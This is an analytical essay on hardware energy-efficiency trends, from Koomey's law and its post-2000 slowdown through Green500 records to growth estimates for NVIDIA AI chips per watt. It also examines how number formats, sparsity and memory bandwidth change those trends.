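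A line fitted to the 30 machines from 2000 onwards in the 2009 list also gives a doubling time of about 2.6 years, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.1 to 3.3. The old figure of 1.57 years is well outside that interval, so the slowdown was statistically detectable before the paper that made the faster trend famous came out.

The long-run fit hid the slowdown because the last decade's machines fall on both sides of the trend line. Those from 2001 are on average 1.8 times more efficient than the line predicts, and those from 2009 are 2.5 times less efficient. The line is too steep for this period, but the fit covers 63 years, so a mismatch over the last nine barely affects it.

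Secondary sources give different dates and figures for the revision because Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at the chipmaker AMD, published it twice. In the first version, in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in April 2015, they gave a doubling time of 2.7 years, according to *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”* (Koomey, 2015). In the longer version, in Electronic Design in November 2016, they gave 2.6 years.

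AMD supplied data on its products from 2008 to 2016, and Koomey found that they lay almost exactly on the revised trend line he had fitted to older data. AMD's products are a narrow sample, but the company had no obvious reason to understate its progress.

It is harder to establish when the trend slowed. Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, which he puts at "2000 or so", while most accounts put it around 2005. The 2009 list fits the later date somewhat better. The average efficiency of its machines doubled every 1.7 years between 2001 and 2004, close to the old trend, but only every 4.3 years between 2004 and 2009. These rates are only suggestive, because the averages for 2001, 2004 and 2009 rest on eight, four and five machines respectively, with different mixes of desktops and servers.

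### Efficiency at peak output and in typical use

Koomey and Naffziger's main argument in Electronic Design was that the slowdown mattered less than it seemed, because a typical computer, by their estimate, runs at its computational peak only 1–2% of the time. They therefore distinguished peak-output efficiency, which the 2011 paper measured, from typical-use efficiency, which takes in the electricity a computer uses over a whole year, including when it is idle or asleep.

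Nobody had good records of how many computations people's computers actually perform in a year, so Koomey and Naffziger used an index instead:

typical-use efficiency = (index of maximum computing speed) / (index of average power over the year)

AMD's notebook processors doubled in efficiency about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016, nearly the original pace of Koomey's law. This measure of efficiency assumes that people keep their processors equally busy from one generation to the next.

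An example with made-up numbers illustrates where the gains came from. A laptop draws 30 watts for the 2% of the time it is working hard and 10 watts the rest of the time, so its average power is 0.6 + 9.8 = 10.4 watts. If engineers cut the idle power to 1 watt, the average falls to about 1.6 watts. The laptop is then 6.6 times as efficient in typical use, although each computation takes as much energy as before.

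Engineers can't keep improving efficiency for long by cutting idle power. In the example, removing the last watt of idle power would bring the average down to 0.6 watts, a further gain of only 2.6 times. After that, all progress would have to come from making the computations themselves more efficient. Koomey and Naffziger expected laptops to reach this point during the 2020s. They had projected that efficiency would double every 1.5 years from 2008 to 2020. AMD reported that its mobile processors improved faster than that, becoming 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, which is a doubling every 1.2 years.

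Servers also improved faster in typical-use efficiency than in peak-output efficiency. On a standard test called SPECpower, peak-output efficiency doubled every 2.9 years from 2009 to 2016, and typical-use efficiency doubled every 1.7 years. For typical use, Koomey and Naffziger divided each server's peak speed by its power at 10% load, since servers in ordinary companies run at about that level. The two rates imply that power at 10% load fell by a factor of about 3.3 relative to power at full load.

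Reductions in idle power are of little use to someone forecasting AI hardware. For example, a chip that draws 1,000 watts when busy and 100 watts when idle, and is busy 90% of the time (assumed figures), averages 910 watts, of which idling accounts for 10. Eliminating idle power would save about 1%.

A forecaster of AI hardware needs the peak-output efficiency trend, even when chips run well below their peak speed. An AI chip that reaches 40% of its peak speed is often waiting for data in the middle of a job, with most of its circuits powered up. Chips that answer users' questions may have quiet hours, when better idle modes would help. But Koomey and Naffziger noted that even in 2016 the heavily used servers of Google, Microsoft and Amazon were following the peak-output trend.

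### A forecast from 2000 to 2025

A forecaster in 2000 did not have Koomey's paper but could have found the same trend, because fitting only the 46 pre-2000 machines on the 2009 list also gives a doubling time of 1.57 years. The table extends that rate for 25 years and compares the result with the revised trend. The second row does the same for the number of transistors on a CPU, using Moore's two-year doubling time. The later trend in that row uses The Stochastic Parrot's estimated doubling times of 2.08 years up to 2009 and 2.44 years afterwards.

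| Quantity | Doubling time assumed in 2000 | Predicted gain by 2025 | Gain on the later trend | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computations per joule | 1.57 years | 62,000× | 780× | 79× |
| Transistors per CPU | 2 years | 5,800× | 1,900× | 3× |

Put in years, the efficiency forecast would have expected a 780-fold gain by 2015, ten years too early.

Both "later trend" figures are estimates rather than direct measurements of computers in 2025. The efficiency row assumes that the 2.6-year doubling time, which Koomey and Naffziger checked up to 2016, continued for nine more years. With the 2.9-year doubling time they found for servers, the gain would be about 390-fold and the error about 160-fold. The transistor estimate is even less certain. Within The Stochastic Parrot's confidence interval for recent chips, the overestimate could be as large as a factor of nine, or there could be none.

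The error also depends on the starting trend. Koomey and colleagues reported that transistor counts doubled every 1.8 years from 1971 to 2006. A forecaster who used that rate instead of Moore's round number would have overestimated later transistor counts by a factor of about eight, which is still a tenth of the error for efficiency. However, some of the growth in transistor counts came from larger chips.

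In a podcast quoted in insideHPC's *Is There a Moore's Law for Energy Efficiency?* (2012), Koomey said that if efficiency kept doubling every year and a half, computers would be 100 times as efficient in ten years. He added that his friends at Intel expected the trend to continue for at least another ten years. At the revised rate, efficiency increases about 14 times in ten years, so his forecast was roughly seven times too high.

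A forecast made even earlier, in 1981, would have been worse. Among the machines on the 2009 list that date from 1946 to 1981, efficiency has a doubling time of 1.28 years. Extrapolating that rate from 1981 would have given a figure about 40 times too high for 2001 and about 400 times too high for 2009. The voltage problem can't explain the 2001 error, because engineers were still lowering voltages for most of the period from 1981 to 2001.

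The more likely cause is the switch from vacuum tubes to transistors around 1960. A logic circuit built from individual transistors used about a tenth of the power of one built from tubes, and that one-off gain made the whole trend line steeper. A long record that includes such a jump can mislead a forecaster even if the underlying rate of progress never slows, because the jump may not be repeated.

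### The record for supercomputers

Supercomputers are a useful check on the trend because they run near full load and their operators report measured power. The TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest computers twice a year since 1993, and it also publishes the Green500, which ranks them by energy efficiency. Both lists use the High Performance Linpack benchmark, in which a computer solves a very large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers.

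The Green500 leader delivered 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt (GFLOPS per watt) in late 2013 and 65.39 in 2023, a 14.5-fold gain in ten years, or a doubling about every 2.6 years. This closely matches Koomey and Naffziger's rate, even though they derived theirs from ordinary PCs and servers and the Green500 leaders mostly rely on graphics processors or similar chips. Starting from 4.5 in 2013, their rate predicts 65 for 2023, while the original Koomey's law predicts 372.

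The efficiency record has risen little since 2023. JEDI, a German system built from NVIDIA's GH200 chips, led the November 2024 list (TOP500, 2024), slightly ahead of a larger system of the same design that reached 70.9 GFLOPS per watt. A year later, KAIROS, a small French machine with the same architecture, took first place with 73.28 GFLOPS per watt (TOP500, *November 2025*, 2025). KAIROS still leads the November 2026 list, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

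| Period | Green500 record (GFLOPS per watt) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 to late 2023 | 4.5 to 65.39 | 2.6 years |
| Late 2023 to November 2026 | 65.39 to 73.28 | 18 years |
| Whole period | 4.5 to 73.28 | 3.2 years |

A forecast made in 2013 with the 2.6-year doubling time would therefore have been accurate for 2023, but its efficiency figure for 2026 would have been twice the actual one. With the original doubling time, the 2026 figure would have been 19 times the actual one.

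The rankings may understate how much chips have improved since 2023, because few new systems are entering them. Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 list are new, the fewest since the project began, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the ten most efficient machines haven't changed places since June. According to ITPro, TOP500's explanation is that AI data centres are buying up the newest hardware. KAIROS uses chips from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which preceded the more efficient B200. Designers of AI chips have also had less reason to improve 64-bit arithmetic, which AI hardly uses.

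The Green500 has become a worse measure of progress in energy efficiency because the best new chips no longer reliably appear on it. A trend line fitted to the list up to 2026 would reflect research centres' purchasing decisions as well as technological progress.

The record-holder, KAIROS, is also an unusually favourable case. It draws only 46 kilowatts and ranked 445th for speed in June 2026, according to TOP500 (2026). Very large systems are generally less efficient. Germany's JUPITER Booster, the most efficient system above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, achieves about 63 GFLOPS per watt, based on figures in Tom's Hardware. The American machines El Capitan and Frontier come to 61 and 55, China's LineShine to 52, and Aurora, also American, to only 26. All of these machines are in service at the same time, and the gap between Aurora and KAIROS equals almost four years of progress at the 2.6-year rate.

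### Was efficiency safer to extrapolate than density?

In 2011 there seemed to be good reason to expect the efficiency trend to continue. Unlike Moore's law, it had already held through the change from tubes to transistors and then to microprocessors. In MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011), Koomey called it "a fundamental characteristic of information technology that uses electrons for switching". He also saw much room for further gains, which he said were "only limited by our cleverness, not the physics". The physicist Richard Feynman had calculated in 1985 that computers could in theory become 100 billion times as efficient, and by 2011 they had improved only about 40,000-fold.

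Feynman's figure is an estimate of how efficient computers can become, and it doesn't help predict how quickly engineers will reach that level. According to the 2011 paper, efficiency gains in transistor-based computers had come mainly from shrinking the transistor, which reduced its power use, size and cost. Efficiency therefore depended on the same process as density, but it also depended on falling voltage, so it was more vulnerable than density when voltage stopped falling.

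Density slowed later and for partly different reasons, so neither index can serve as a safe fallback for the other.

The new rate was fairly stable once it had set in, which counts in favour of efficiency as an index. A doubling every 2.6 years described PCs and servers from 2000 to 2009, AMD's processors to 2016 and the supercomputer record to 2023. A forecaster who knew about the slowdown could have done well for two decades, but almost nobody knew at first. Koomey was still describing a 100-fold gain per decade in 2012, and he and Naffziger published the slower rate only in 2015, at least ten years after the trend had changed.

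## How fast are AI chips improving per watt?

Published estimates of growth in AI hardware's energy efficiency range from 34% to 55% a year. Much of the gap comes from 2017, when NVIDIA added circuits for multiplying matrices to its data-centre chips and their efficiency rose about sixfold in one year. Since then, the efficiency of NVIDIA's leading chip has grown by only about 22% to 27% a year, or doubled roughly every three years. That is no faster than the slower trend Koomey found in ordinary computers after 2000.

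### The MIT measurement

The most detailed measurement comes from Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT, who collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They chose NVIDIA because it has more than 90% of data-centre GPU sales. They used the peak figures in NVIDIA's documentation for speed and thermal design power (TDP) for power.

The team fitted its exponential curve to all 102 chips and separately to the top chip of each year. The top chip is the one with the highest peak speed, averaged across 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, among chips with a known price. There are 18 top chips, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025.

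To follow FP16 performance over 18 years, the team used 32-bit speed for NVIDIA chips from before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware. Since 2017, the chips have had both general-purpose arithmetic units, called "CUDA cores", and "tensor cores", which multiply small blocks of numbers in one operation. A chip can't reach peak speed on both at once, so the team counted only tensor cores on chips that have them.

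| Annual growth, 2007–2025 | Top GPU of each year | R² | All 102 GPUs | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 68.7% | 0.98 | 62.3% | 0.91 |
| TDP | 8.6% | 0.73 | 4.6% | 0.16 |
| FP16 speed per watt | 55.4% | 0.96 | about 55% | 0.92 |

R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for. The per-watt figure for all GPUs is the growth in speed divided by the growth in power (1.623 / 1.046 = 1.552).

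The trend line for TDP across all the GPUs explains very little of the variation, because 60 of the 102 chips are rated between 200 and 300 watts. A standard expansion card can draw only about 300 watts without special cabling. The TDP of the top chips rose past that limit, from 171 watts to 1,100. Their speed also grew faster than that of the full set, so efficiency improved at almost the same rate in both groups.

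An R² of 0.96 on 18 chips gives a 90% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 62% a year by the usual formula, compared with about 52% to 59% for all 102 chips. Both intervals assume that the chips scatter randomly around a steady trend, which is a poor assumption here.

At 55.4% a year, efficiency doubles every 1.57 years, the same doubling time as in the original Koomey's law. This match does not by itself show that AI chips have restored the law.

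### The jump in 2017

Splitting the record at the arrival of tensor cores makes the trend look very different. The next table uses NVIDIA's published specifications for its top chips.

| Period | Chips | Gain in FP16 per watt | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2016 | C870 to P100 | 35× | 48% |
| 2016–2017 | P100 to V100 | 5.9× | 490% |
| 2017–2025 | V100 to B300 | 4.9× | 22% |
| Whole period | C870 to B300 | 1,010× | 47% |

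Efficiency rose more in the one year from 2016 to 2017 than in the eight years that followed. Recent growth is somewhat faster, at 27% a year, if the series ends with the B200 in 2024 rather than the B300. The B300 has the same peak FP16 speed as the B200 but is rated 100 watts higher, because NVIDIA focused its improvements on FP4.

The growth rate between the first and last chips is 47%, well below the fitted 55.4%. A fitted line exaggerates a jump near the middle of a record, because the line tilts to pass through a low group of points and then a high one. A jump exactly halfway through adds 1.5 times as much to the slope as the same gain spread evenly over the period.

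The V100's tensor cores are four times as fast in FP16 as its general-purpose units, at 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s compared with 31 × 10¹². A line fitted to the specifications of the 18 top chips gives growth of 55% a year, matching the MIT result. Dividing the speed of every chip since 2017 by four, to remove the estimated gain from tensor cores, lowers this to 39%. The arrival of 16-bit hardware in 2016 gave another one-off doubling, and removing that as well leaves 32%.

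Anyone who bought a V100 in 2017 got these one-off gains, but forecasters can't count on another jump of this size, just as they couldn't after the switch from vacuum tubes to transistors. One such jump in 18 years is very little evidence about how often they happen.

### Why Epoch's estimate is lower

Epoch AI's estimate of 40% a year comes from a database of more than 170 accelerators. According to Epoch AI's *machine learning hardware*, the database includes chips that someone has used to train a notable AI model or rents out for AI work, as well as chips that their makers clearly designed for AI. So it covers Google's TPUs (tensor processing units, which are designed for AI) and GPUs from several companies.

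Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why Epoch's growth rates are lower than theirs. Epoch's mixture gives a lot of weight to chips that few people use. Epoch also tracks tensor cores and general-purpose units as separate series, so neither trend includes the jump between them. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for combining the series because the two kinds of unit compete for the same space on the chip. On the B300, for instance, NVIDIA cut back the 64-bit units and gave priority to the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

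Combining general-purpose units and tensor cores better describes what buyers of NVIDIA chips received. Separating them is safer for a forecast, because a designer can move from general-purpose units to tensor cores only once. The 39% that remains after removing the tensor-core jump is close to Epoch's 40%, which suggests that the treatment of tensor cores explains most of the gap between the two studies. The match is probably partly luck, since the studies also cover different chips and years.

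The gap in speed is even larger than the gap in efficiency. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimates that 16-bit speed grows 36% a year, not counting additional gains from tensor cores. The MIT figure for all GPUs is 62%. Combining Rahman's 36% with Epoch's 40% for efficiency would wrongly imply that chips use less power each year, because the efficiency figure is for leading chips, while the speed trend covers AI hardware more broadly.

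Including other companies makes little difference for GPUs. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, AMD's best chip of 2025, the MI355X, is 12% faster than NVIDIA's B300 in FP16 but has a 27% higher TDP, so it is about 12% less efficient. Specialised chips are more competitive. Epoch AI lists the MTIA, which Meta designed for its own data centres, at up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, about 50% more than the H100 and nearly as many as the later B200.

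Epoch published its estimate of 40% a year in October 2024, before it knew the power ratings of the Blackwell chips, so those chips offer a small test of it. The H100 achieved 1.41 × 10¹² FLOP per joule in 2022. Growth of 40% a year would raise that to 2.8 × 10¹² in 2024 and 3.9 × 10¹² in 2025. The B200 reached 2.25 × 10¹² and the B300 about 2.05 × 10¹². After three years, the 40% trend was too high by a factor of 1.9, though this comparison covers only NVIDIA's chips.

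Newer estimates are scarce. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a topic page with entries up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, tracks performance per dollar but gives no trend for performance per watt. The MIT data ends with the B300, so it doesn't include Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

### Whole AI supercomputers

Companies run thousands of AI chips together in buildings that also need power for ordinary processors, networking and cooling. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) measured the efficiency of entire systems. They collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit arithmetic when they started up.

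"Trends in AI Supercomputers" reports that efficiency grew by a factor of 1.34 a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43), doubling about every 2.4 years. The paper divides each system's peak speed by the peak power of the whole data centre, so its efficiency figures are much lower than those for a chip alone. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 H100s and H200s and needed an estimated 300 megawatts. That is 1,500 watts per chip, compared with an H100's thermal design power of 700 watts.

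The extra power lowers efficiency, but it affects the trend only if its share of the total changes. Pilz and colleagues could hardly have detected such a change, because they estimated a system's power from the number and type of its chips when the owner hadn't reported it, and they assumed that AI chips always account for the same share of the computing equipment's power. For cooling and power conversion, they used industry-wide trends in power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total power to the power that reaches its computing equipment. These trends contributed less than 5% a year.

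Most of the measured gain therefore comes from the chips. Even if better buildings had contributed the full 5%, the chips would still have improved by about 28% a year (1.34 / 1.05 = 1.28), which is close to the 27% between the V100 and the B200. The two figures agree largely because they cover a similar period. The V100 supplied more than 90% of the computing power in the dataset from 2019 to 2021, so the jump to tensor cores had mostly happened before the study began.

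The supercomputer trend is still slightly faster than the chip trend since 2017, and the two systems at either end of the record suggest why. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100s that required 13 megawatts of power. At 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip, its efficiency was about 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. The efficiency of Colossus was about 6.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, only 2.5 times as high after six years, or a gain of 16% a year.

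Summit already used the best chip available. Some other early systems, such as China's Sunway OceanLight, whose processors serve mainly as CPUs, used much less suitable chips. The regression counts every system equally, so the shift from such machines to GPU clusters probably raised the trend. However, the comparison of Summit and Colossus depends on only two power figures, and the one for Colossus is an estimate.

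| Estimate | Hardware | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Top NVIDIA GPU of each year | 2007–2025 | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Epoch AI | Leading GPUs and TPUs | Up to 2024 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Pilz and colleagues | Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 34% | 2.4 years |
| NVIDIA's specifications | V100 to B200 | 2017–2024 | 27% | 2.9 years |

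If energy efficiency grows 55% a year from the B200's level in 2024, it will reach about 32 × 10¹² FLOP per joule in 2030. At 27% a year, it will reach only about 9.5 × 10¹².

### Where the gains came from

To see what density contributed, it helps to write efficiency as the product of two other quantities:

FLOP per joule = (FLOP/s per transistor) × (transistors per watt)

The first factor rises when designers get more arithmetic out of each transistor, for example by building more tensor cores or raising the clock speed. The second rises when each transistor uses less power, because it needs less energy to switch or switches less often. The next table applies this breakdown to four generations of NVIDIA chips, using NVIDIA's specifications for dense FP16 on tensor cores.

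| | V100 (2017) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (10¹² FLOP/s) | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| TDP (watts) | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Transistors (billions) | 21.1 | 54.2 | 80 | 208 |
| FLOP/s per transistor | 5,900 | 5,800 | 12,400 | 10,800 |
| Transistors per watt (millions) | 70 | 136 | 114 | 208 |
| FLOP per joule (10¹²) | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1.41 | 2.25 |
| Transistors per mm² (millions) | 26 | 66 | 98 | 130 |

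From the V100 to the B200, energy efficiency rose 5.4-fold and transistor density rose 5.0-fold. Although these totals are similar, density did not track efficiency from one chip to the next. It rose faster than efficiency at first and more slowly afterwards.

The "remainder" in the next table is the actual efficiency gain divided by the gain that the square-root rule predicts from density.

| Step | Efficiency | FLOP/s per transistor | Transistors per watt | Density | Gain predicted from density | Remainder |
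|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 1.87× | 0.97× | 1.93× | 2.53× | 1.59× | 1.18× |
| A100 to H100 | 1.81× | 2.15× | 0.84× | 1.50× | 1.22× | 1.48× |
| H100 to B200 | 1.59× | 0.88× | 1.82× | 1.32× | 1.15× | 1.39× |
| V100 to B200 | 5.40× | 1.83× | 2.96× | 5.02× | 2.24× | 2.41× |

Density could explain most of the efficiency gain from the V100 to the A100. NVIDIA moved from TSMC's 12-nanometre process to its 7-nanometre process, and each transistor used about half as much power. Arithmetic per transistor hardly changed, partly because NVIDIA used many of the new transistors for cache.

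From the A100 to the H100, the gain came mainly from design. The H100's tensor cores do twice as much arithmetic per clock cycle, its clock runs 30% faster during that work, and it has 22% more of the blocks that contain the cores. Together, these changes make the chip 3.2 times as fast (2 × 1.30 × 1.22 = 3.17) with only 1.5 times as many transistors. But transistors that do more work also use more power, so the number of transistors per watt fell.

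The H100 and B200 use variants of the same process, so even the 1.15-fold gain that the rule attributes to density is probably too high. Joining two dies in one package doesn't raise efficiency by itself. One possible explanation for the efficiency gain is that NVIDIA runs each die at lower power, with about 500 watts available to each of the B200's two dies compared with 700 watts for the H100's single die.

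The B100, a slower version of the B200, shows roughly how much gentler running improves efficiency. It appears to be the most efficient chip in the MIT data, at 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. NVIDIA rates it at 700 watts, 30% less than the B200, but it is also 22% slower, so its efficiency is only 11% higher. If reducing the H100's power would have a similar effect, gentler running accounts for perhaps a quarter to a third of the B200's remaining efficiency gain. The rest presumably came from better circuit design and the refined manufacturing process, but the specifications alone don't show how much each contributed.

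The effect of tensor cores is clearest one generation earlier, between the P100 and the V100, when efficiency rose 5.9-fold even though transistor density rose only 3%. Tensor cores accounted for a factor of four, and other changes accounted for the remaining factor of 1.5.

Over the three later steps, density could explain about half of the efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the steps add up. This division is rough because the two factors in the formula affect each other. A faster clock raises the arithmetic per transistor and lowers the number of transistors per watt. Extra cache, which is mostly idle, does the opposite. The first factor therefore does not reflect design alone, nor the second manufacturing alone.

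### Could someone in 2020 have predicted 2025?

The next table shows what a forecaster in 2020 would have predicted for 2025 by fitting one line to the efficiency of each year's top NVIDIA chip, as the MIT study later did, and another to its density. It compares both predictions with the B300. The table uses the B200's density for the B300 because the two chips have the same number of transistors and use the same process. The lower two rows use only the top chips from 2017 to 2020, all of which have tensor cores.

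| Index | Years fitted | Growth per year | Projection for 2025 | Actual | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per joule (10¹²) | 2007–2020 | 62% | 8.5 | 2.05 | 4.2× |
| Transistors per mm² (millions) | 2007–2020 | 29% | 190 | 130 | 1.5× |
| FLOP per joule (10¹²) | 2017–2020 | 23% | 2.0 | 2.05 | None |
| Transistors per mm² (millions) | 2017–2020 | 32% | 200 | 130 | 1.5× |

With the longer record, extrapolating efficiency worked much worse than extrapolating transistor density. The 2017 jump in efficiency came late enough in those data to make the fitted line very steep, and no comparable jump followed. Ending the comparison at the B300 slightly overstates the error because that chip gained nothing in FP16, but the line was already too high by a factor of 2.3 for the B200 in 2024.

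Density growth also fell short of its trend, but because that trend was slower, extrapolating it would have produced a smaller error. Between the A100 and the B300, density grew by about 15% a year, roughly half its fitted rate, while efficiency grew by about 21% a year, a third of its fitted rate.

Starting the record in 2017 reverses the result. A line through the four top chips since then predicts the B300's efficiency almost perfectly, while the density forecast is no better than before. A forecaster who understood that tensor cores were a one-off could have justified starting there. Still, four points are very few, three of them are versions of the V100, and the right starting year is easy to choose in hindsight.

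A correct density forecast is also of limited use for predicting how much computing a watt will support. Applying the square-root rule to the A100, with the 2020 density forecast of 190 million transistors per square millimetre, gives 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP per joule for 2025. This is too low by a factor of about 1.5 because it leaves out all improvements in design. Extrapolating efficiency itself from 2007 produced a larger error, with a figure 4.2 times too high.

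Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue at the same rates, because many of the improvements came from short-term measures such as lower precision and multi-die chips. For FP16 on a single chip, the record since 2017 supports a central forecast of about 25% a year. A higher forecast needs a specific reason, such as a new kind of arithmetic unit already on a manufacturer's roadmap.

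## How much does the trend depend on what is counted?

Between the Pascal generation (2016, including the P100) and the Blackwell generation (2024, including the B200), NVIDIA's data-centre chips became about 28 times as energy-efficient at 16-bit arithmetic, but only 2.3 times as efficient at reading data from memory. For generating a token of text, NVIDIA claims a 45,000-fold gain between the same generations. An efficiency trend is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which work and which power use it covers.

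### Taking apart the 1,000-fold claim

Huang's law has no fixed definition. According to The Chip Letter, the Wall Street Journal described it in 2020 as AI chips more than doubling in performance every two years, or more than 16-fold in eight years. At Computex in June 2024, Huang claimed a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, or a doubling about every 0.8 years.

The claim starts with the P100 at 19 × 10¹² FLOP/s in FP16 and ends with the B200 at 20,000 × 10¹² FLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity. Lockwood, who keeps an online reference on data-centre hardware, lists the B200's speed in every format. Sparsity doubles the speed, and so does each halving of the number of bits. The B200 is therefore eight times as fast in sparse FP4 as in dense FP16, where it reaches 2,500 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

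Power also rose. NVIDIA gives the P100 a maximum power of 250 watts and a more exact speed of 18.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The 20,000 figure belongs to the version of the B200 inside the GB200, which has a TDP of 1,200 watts. (The 1,000-watt version reaches 18,000.)

| What one compares | Gain, 2016–2024 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 with sparsity against FP16, as NVIDIA does | 1,070× | 139% |
| The same without sparsity | 535× | 119% |
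| FP16 on both chips | 134× | 84% |
| FP16 per rated watt | 28× | 52% |
| FP16 per rated watt, without the fourfold gain from tensor cores | 7× | 27% |

The last row matches the growth in efficiency from the V100 to the B200, after tensor cores arrived. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit a line to the five chips in Huang's chart and get growth of 138% a year. Their highest estimate for growth in speed, which includes sparsity, is 73% a year.

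In Merritt's account, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, splits a 1,000-fold gain in the speed of inference (running a trained model) over an earlier decade into four factors. Simpler number formats gave a 16-fold gain, more complex instructions 12.5-fold, better manufacturing only 2.5-fold and sparsity 2-fold.

Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extends the record to twelve years and a 5,000-fold gain in speed. He puts the efficiency gain at 1,250-fold, which implies that power per chip rose fourfold. He credits number formats with a gain of up to 32-fold, although the number of bits fell only eightfold, from 32 to 4. A multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so shorter formats leave room for many more multipliers. Dividing out 32-fold for formats and 2-fold for sparsity leaves an efficiency gain of about 20-fold, or 28% a year, assuming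 formats helped efficiency as much as speed.

Dally's slides also show why complex instructions saved so much energy, and why they can't save that much again. On an older manufacturing process, a single 16-bit multiply-and-add used 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but fetching and decoding the instruction and its data used about 30, so this overhead was 95% of the total. A tensor-core instruction does 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic with the same overhead, which cuts the overhead's share to about 21%. Removing the remaining overhead entirely would make the chip only 1.27 times as efficient.

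### Is a smaller number format real progress?

Del Sozzo and colleagues call the mixing of number formats in Huang's law questionable for describing past progress and "certainly incorrect" for prediction, since bit widths can't keep shrinking. NVIDIA went from 16 bits to 4 in eight years. At that pace, it would reach 1 bit in another eight years and a quarter of a bit, which is impossible, eight years after that. Even if 1-bit arithmetic worked for every model, narrower formats could contribute only one more factor of four.

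However, a customer whose model works in FP4 does get the extra output. NVIDIA says that its 4-bit format, NVFP4, often comes within about 1% of the accuracy of an 8-bit format and takes up to 3.5 times less memory than FP16. (The saving is less than fourfold because each small block of numbers carries a shared scale factor.) NVIDIA's figures apply to running models, or inference. Dally said at a National Academies workshop that reducing precision was harder for training than for inference (*Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions*, 2025).

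Both sides can be right because they answer different questions. Anyone measuring what buyers gained between 2016 and 2024 should count lower precision wherever models still worked acceptably with it. A forecaster should leave it out of the trend and add any further reduction in precision as a separate, limited step. Dally himself told the workshop that number formats and complex instructions were "largely mined out".

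Whether a new chip is more efficient than its predecessor can depend on the number format. According to the specifications in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, the B200 performs 59% more FP16 operations per rated watt than the H100. With each chip using its smallest format, FP4 on the B200 and FP8 on the H100, the B200 performs 3.2 times as many operations per rated watt. But it is 58% less efficient than the H100 in 64-bit tensor-core arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations.

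There is less reason to include sparsity in the trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat it as a property of the data, since the chip runs faster only when the zeros fall in the required pattern. NVIDIA introduced hardware support for sparsity in 2020, so a line fitted through older dense figures and newer sparse ones rises too steeply. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data on all NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, counting sparsity adds about ten percentage points to annual growth.

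### Why memory has its own trend

Even a consistent count of FLOP can be the wrong measure, because arithmetic is not always the main limit on a chip's speed. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), which introduces the company's first chip, divides serving a language model into two phases. In "prefill", the chip processes all the words of the prompt together, and arithmetic is the bottleneck. In "decode", it writes the answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip can read data from memory) matters more.

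Decode can be lopsided, for example when a 1,000-watt B200 runs a 70-billion-parameter model in FP16 for one user.

1. For every token, the chip has to read all the parameters from memory. At two bytes each, that is 140 billion bytes. The B200 reads 8 × 10¹² bytes per second, so this takes 17.5 milliseconds.
2. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 140 billion operations. At the chip's dense peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, they take 0.06 milliseconds.

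The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling their speed would make almost no difference, while doubling the bandwidth would nearly double the output. Bandwidth per watt is the same quantity as bytes per joule, so in this case

tokens per joule = (bytes per joule) / (bytes read per token)

The efficiency trend depends on whether one counts arithmetic or memory bandwidth. For the top NVIDIA chip of each year, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that bandwidth per watt grew 19.4% a year, while FP16 speed per watt grew 55.4%. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 2.4-fold and 9.1-fold. A five-year forecast that used the FP16 rate for work limited by memory bandwidth would therefore be too high by a factor of 3.7.

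The 19.4% includes a one-off jump too. In 2016, NVIDIA adopted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips beside the processor, and bandwidth more than doubled from the previous generation's best. From the P100, which already had HBM, to the 1,200-watt B200, bandwidth rose from 732 to 8,000 gigabytes per second, but bandwidth per rated watt rose only 2.3-fold, or about 11% a year.

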